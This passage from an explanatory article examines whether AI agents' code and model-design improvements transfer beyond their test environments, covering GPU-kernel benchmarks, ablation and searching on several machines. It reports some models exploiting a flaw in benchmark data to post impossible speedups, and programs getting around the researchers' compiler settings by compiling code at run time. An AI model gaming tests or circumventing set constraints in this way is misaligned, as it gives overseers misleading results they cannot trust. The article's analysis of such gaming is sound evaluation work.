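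Some of the failures came from the platforms' software. For example, the compiler for Moore Threads chips repeatedly rejected code that mixed 32-bit and 64-bit integers. These results matter to a team that plans to run its agent separately on every platform, but they can't be used to predict whether a kernel that an agent has already tuned on an Nvidia GPU will be fast on another vendor's chip.

### Comparison with kernels in production

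Production can differ from a benchmark in its workloads and in what the new program has to replace. For *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from records of Alibaba's production systems, covering more than 10,000 accelerators. It contains 30 operations with 440 input shapes and weights each operation by its share of GPU time. The top five operations account for about 64% of the weight.

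On the median operation, none of the six agents produced a kernel as fast as the one already in use. GPT-5.5's kernels ran 3.06 times as fast as the reference code compiled with PyTorch's compiler, but 0.85 times as fast as the deployed kernels. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 2.29 and 0.99. The other four agents' kernels ran 0.12 to 0.33 times as fast as the deployed kernels. These medians exclude operations for which an agent produced no correct kernel.

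Giving more weight to the operations that use the most GPU time also changed which model looked better. Opus 4.7 came closer to the deployed kernels on the median operation, but GPT-5.5 got nearly twice as close to the hardware's limit on the weighted measure.

This test was hard for reasons that have little to do with overfitting. The agents had to write in FlyDSL, a language that barely appears in their training data, and they had no special help with optimization. Yang and colleagues then gave two of the models a workflow with profiling tools and a library of reference kernels. On three operations, the resulting kernels ran 1.06 to 1.31 times as fast as the deployed ones. Each result comes from a single timed run on one input shape, so it doesn't show that the new kernels could replace the deployed ones on every shape used in production.

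Newer models have also beaten expert code on a standard scientific problem. In *Omokage*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 28 models write GPU versions of 30 small numerical programs. On a simulation of heat spreading through a solid, Claude Fable 5.2's version was 2.5 times as fast as a published hand-tuned one. The researchers caution that optimizing such a calculation inside a full application may still be hard.

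### Model changes that carried over

The best evidence that an agent's improvements can carry over comes from model design. In *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, Wijaya (2026) adapted Karpathy's autoresearch loop to English text, protein sequences, and drug-like molecules written as strings of characters. For each kind of data, an agent searched for a good small language model, with five minutes of training per experiment. The study ran 3,106 experiments, including controls.

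The winning designs differed by type of data more than chance would explain. Wijaya concludes that they differed because the searches took different paths, not because the data needed different models. All 41 changes that Wijaya tested on the other types of data lost less than 1% there. Wijaya also swapped whole designs among the three types of data, and four of the six swaps gave slightly better results than the design tuned for that data. The protein design beat the molecule design on molecules by 0.71%.

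But the 1% limit is generous because the gains were small. On English text, the agent improved the score by 0.030 bits per byte, from 1.153 to 1.123. A loss of 1% is 0.011, so a change could lose more than a third of that gain and still count as carrying over. The worst swap, which used the protein design on English text, lost 0.80%, or about 30% of the gain. On molecules, 1% is more than half the gain, and on proteins all the methods in the study ended within 0.3% of one another. The results rule out a large loss in score, but a design could still have lost a good part of its improvement.

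Some of the most useful changes were well known. The agent rediscovered gated layers and a way for parts of the model to share intermediate results, both common in large language models. Researchers had already tried these in many settings, so it is less surprising that they worked on all three kinds of data.

Every transfer test also kept the short training time. In a separate check on molecules, Wijaya trained 20 designs for both five minutes and two hours. The rank correlation between the two results was 0.54, which means that roughly three in ten pairs of designs would switch order. A design that transfers to new data can therefore still be the wrong choice for a longer training run.

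In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents developed training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used in their search, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one they had used. According to Anthropic, these methods also worked in Petri, which tests models in long simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

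These tests changed the questions, the form of the conversation and the size of the model, so they cover far more than a new random split would. The method carried over, but the researchers applied it afresh to each larger model. That is an easier test than moving a finished program, because the new training run can adapt to the new model. The 4.7-fold increase in model size is also small compared with the range of sizes in use.

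### Changing one property at a time

When a gain shrinks in a new environment, several properties have usually changed at once. The inventory of the test environment lists the possible causes, and the team can test each one by starting from the original environment and changing only that property.

Suppose the agent that worked on the log parser finishes with a version that is 1.80 times as fast as the old one in the test environment. On a production server, which has an Intel processor, files from other customers and 16 parsers running at once, the speedup is only 1.08×. The engineer measures both versions in three more environments, each with one of these differences:

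| Environment | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Test environment | 1.80× |
| Intel processor, everything else unchanged | 1.80× |
| Other customers' files, everything else unchanged | 1.50× |
| 16 parsers at once, everything else unchanged | 1.30× |
| All three differences | 1.08× |

The processor does not affect the speedup. The new files reduce it by a factor of $1.80/1.50 = 1.20$, and the heavier load reduces it by a factor of $1.80/1.30 \approx 1.39$. Multiplied together, these factors give $1.20 \times 1.39 \approx 1.67$, which accounts for the whole drop from 1.80× to 1.08×.

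If the separate factors had explained much less than the total, some properties would be interacting. For instance, a large lookup table might fit in the cache on either processor when one parser runs, but only on the AMD processor when 16 run. The engineer would then have to change properties in pairs. It also helps to start from production and restore one property of the test environment at a time.

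When a property can take many values, the whole range is worth measuring. Zhang and colleagues did this with Gemini 4 Neon's version of the heat simulation. The benchmark checks only the state after 1,046 time steps. Neon's program uses a mathematical transform to compute that state directly, which made it 22 times as fast as code generated by AN5D, an established tool for such simulations.

The researchers then ran the same program with between 2 and 2,048 steps. Below 56 steps, it doesn't use the transform and is slower than AN5D. From 56 steps on, the jump takes 11 to 25 milliseconds regardless of how many steps it skips, so it saves time only when it skips enough. The program matched the speed of Fable 5.2's at 128 steps and overtook the researchers' own best version only at 256. Fable's program is therefore the better choice for somebody who needs to see the temperatures every 100 steps,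 even though Neon's is far ahead on the benchmark.

The contents of the input can matter just as much as its size. Another task in the same study was finding the shortest routes between all points in a network. The researchers first chose each link's length at random from 0 to 256. Every point then had about 25 links of length zero, which connected the whole network, so every shortest route also had length zero. Four models exploited this and wrote programs that ran 24 to 78 times faster than the calculated limit for the original method. The researchers then switched to real delays measured on the internet and reran all the agents from scratch, and no program exceeded the limit. Because the agents wrote new programs, the rerun doesn't show how the old ones would have performed on the new data, but it does show that the extreme speeds depended on the old data.

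### Removing changes one by one

Once the engineer knows which property matters, they can find which part of the program to fix by removing each of the agent's changes in turn and measuring the program without it. Machine-learning researchers call this ablation.

The invented parser has three changes. It no longer copies each line before reading it, it has a built-in table of customer A's field names, and it has a large lookup table for converting dates. The engineer builds three more versions, each without one of the changes:

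| Version | Test environment | Production server |
|---|---|---|
| All three changes | 1.80× | 1.08× |
| Without the copying change | 1.50× | 0.90× |
| Without the field-name table | 1.50× | 1.08× |
| Without the date table | 1.44× | 1.20× |

Avoiding the copy makes the parser 1.20 times as fast in both places, so it is a general improvement. The field-name table helps only with customer A's files. The date table makes the parser 1.25 times as fast on the test server but slows it down in production, where 16 parsers share the cache.

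The engineer should therefore remove the date table. Removing it lowers the test score from 1.80× to 1.44× but makes the parser 11% faster in production. An agent that sees only the test score would not make this change. The field-name table does no harm, so whether to keep it depends on how many of the files come from customer A and whether anyone wants to maintain it.

Ablation can miss changes that overlap. If the agent added two caches that store the same results, removing either one has almost no effect, because the program can still use the other. Adding each change separately to the original program would reveal the overlap. Testing every combination is rarely possible, since 20 changes have more than a million combinations. If the agent kept a hundred changes and only one is likely to be at fault, the engineer can remove half, see whether the problem is still there, and continue with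 the half that contains it. This takes about seven tests instead of a hundred.

Small effects can also be misleading. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, removing 20 harmless changes one at a time will produce one false alarm on average. Removing code also changes the program's memory layout, which can affect measured performance, so the engineer should rebuild each important version with several layouts.

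The agent can make this work easier during the run. In Yang and colleagues' workflow, each edit is limited to one kind of optimization, such as the memory layout or the choice of instructions, and the agent records the result before trying another. This slows the search, but reviewers can then see from the log which kind of edit produced each gain. Without such a log, a fresh agent can try to rebuild the program from a short summary, which will often leave out details that fit only the test.

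### Reading the code for traces of the test

Reading the code can reveal some dependencies, such as numbers that match the test's exact input sizes or range of values, and anything that names a file, customer or chip.

In *Omokage*, 26 programs used special instructions that the researchers' compiler settings did not allow. The models got around the settings by having their programs compile part of their own code at run time, for the exact type of chip in the test machine. A reader can tell from the code alone that these programs will need changes for a different GPU.

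Whether a suspicious constant is a fault depends on which inputs the program has to handle. Eighteen programs in the study split each number into two less precise parts using a fixed scale that suited inputs between −1 and 1. The researchers accepted this because the task specified that range. In a program for general use, the same scale could make the answers inaccurate.

A program can also check whether its shortcut applies. For a task that predicts how a strand of RNA folds, Claude Opus 5.5 sped up the program by storing intermediate results as 16-bit numbers, and made it switch back to 32 bits if the results did not fit. Unusual inputs then run more slowly but still give correct results. When an engineer finds a constant that matches the test, adding a check like this is often better than removing the optimization.

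Language models can do much of the reading, but they make many mistakes. In the same study, a model examined each agent's code and the record of its work without running anything. It reported 77 bugs in 67 programs that had passed the tests. A second agent then ran the programs and reproduced 56 of the bugs, rejected nine, and could not reproduce or test the other 12.

The reviewer was worse at recognizing new algorithms. It seems to have flagged 38 programs as having one, but 13 had no change in algorithm, four only rearranged the old algorithm, and three changed a part that no test input reached. The other 18 were real cases, and the researchers found one more by hand that the reviewer had not flagged.

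It therefore makes sense to require a test with every claim. If a model reports that a program depends on the file size, it should supply a file that shows the problem. This removes most false alarms with little effort, but it doesn't catch problems the model overlooks.

### Searching in several environments from the start

A team can score every candidate in several environments during the search instead of repairing the program afterwards. Thompson proposed this in 1996 and later tried it by evolving circuits on several chips held at different temperatures. In 2000, Thompson and Paul Layzell described one of these circuits, which could distinguish two tones across the range of conditions used in the search.

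It works because a quirk of one machine usually doesn't help on the others. Suppose the general effects of an agent's changes have a standard deviation of $g$, and the effects specific to each machine have a standard deviation of $q$ and are independent. If the agent picks the change with the best average over $m$ machines, the general share of the winner's apparent gain is

$$\frac{g^2}{g^2 + q^2/m}.$$

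With $g = 1\%$ and $q = 2\%$, this is 20% for one machine and 50% for four. Testing on four machines also takes four times as many measurements, so the fairest comparison gives both searches the same budget. With 100 measurements and no timing noise, the earlier formula for the best of many scores gives:

| | One machine | Four machines |
|---|---|---|
| Changes tried | 100 | 25 |
| Winner's gain on the machines in the search | 5.6% | 2.8% |
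| Winner's gain on a new machine | 1.1% | 1.4% |

The search on four machines tries a quarter as many changes as the search on one, but the change it finds works better on new machines. Its gain on the machines it uses is only half as large. A team with only one kind of machine therefore does better to search on that machine alone. If machine-specific effects were small, with $q$ at 0.5%, the search on one machine would also find the better change for new machines, because it could try more changes.

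More general programs lose varying amounts of peak performance. For most of the *KernelFoundry* problems, one well-chosen kernel came within 8% of the faster kernel on both chips. In Yang and colleagues' study, a deployed attention kernel written for inputs of many different lengths reached 36% of the hardware's limit on one awkward shape, while a kernel that an agent had tuned for that shape reached 42%, making it 1.17 times as fast. In both cases, though, the compared programs also differed in ways other than generality. A cleaner test would run the same agent with the same budget once on a single machine and once on several, but none of these studies did that.

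The four machines should differ in the ways that matter in use. Identical servers share the same quirks, so the $q^2/m$ term would hardly shrink. The team also has to compare each candidate with the baseline on the same machine. If it sent candidates to whichever machine was free and compared their raw times, a mediocre change could rank first because it ran on the fastest machine.

An average speedup can hide a slowdown on most machines. A change that makes the program twice as fast on one machine and 10% slower on three others has an average speedup of about 1.10×, using the geometric mean. If most users have one of the other three, this is a bad change. The simplest protection is to reject any change that is slower than the baseline on any machine by more than the usual timing error, and then choose the one with the best average from the rest. A stricter rule would reject good changes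 more often as the team adds machines, because each machine adds another chance for noise to look like a slowdown.

To save time, the agent can try each change on one machine and send only the promising ones to the others. If half the changes pass the first test, this averages 2.5 measurements per change instead of four. The agent will miss changes that help everywhere except on the first machine, so it is a good idea to vary which machine goes first.

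A team can also keep the general program and tune only a few numbers in it. *KernelFoundry* has the language model mark values such as block sizes as adjustable, then tries several settings on the actual GPU. On 20 problems on an Nvidia GPU, this tuning raised the average speedup from 2.05× to 2.10×. The gain is small, but the tuning is quick enough to repeat on each type of machine, and the team maintains only one program.

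A search that uses several machines can still overfit to that group. If the team has five suitable machines, it should use four for the search and keep the fifth for the final test. The fifth should be the one that differs most from the others, provided that people will use the program on machines like it.
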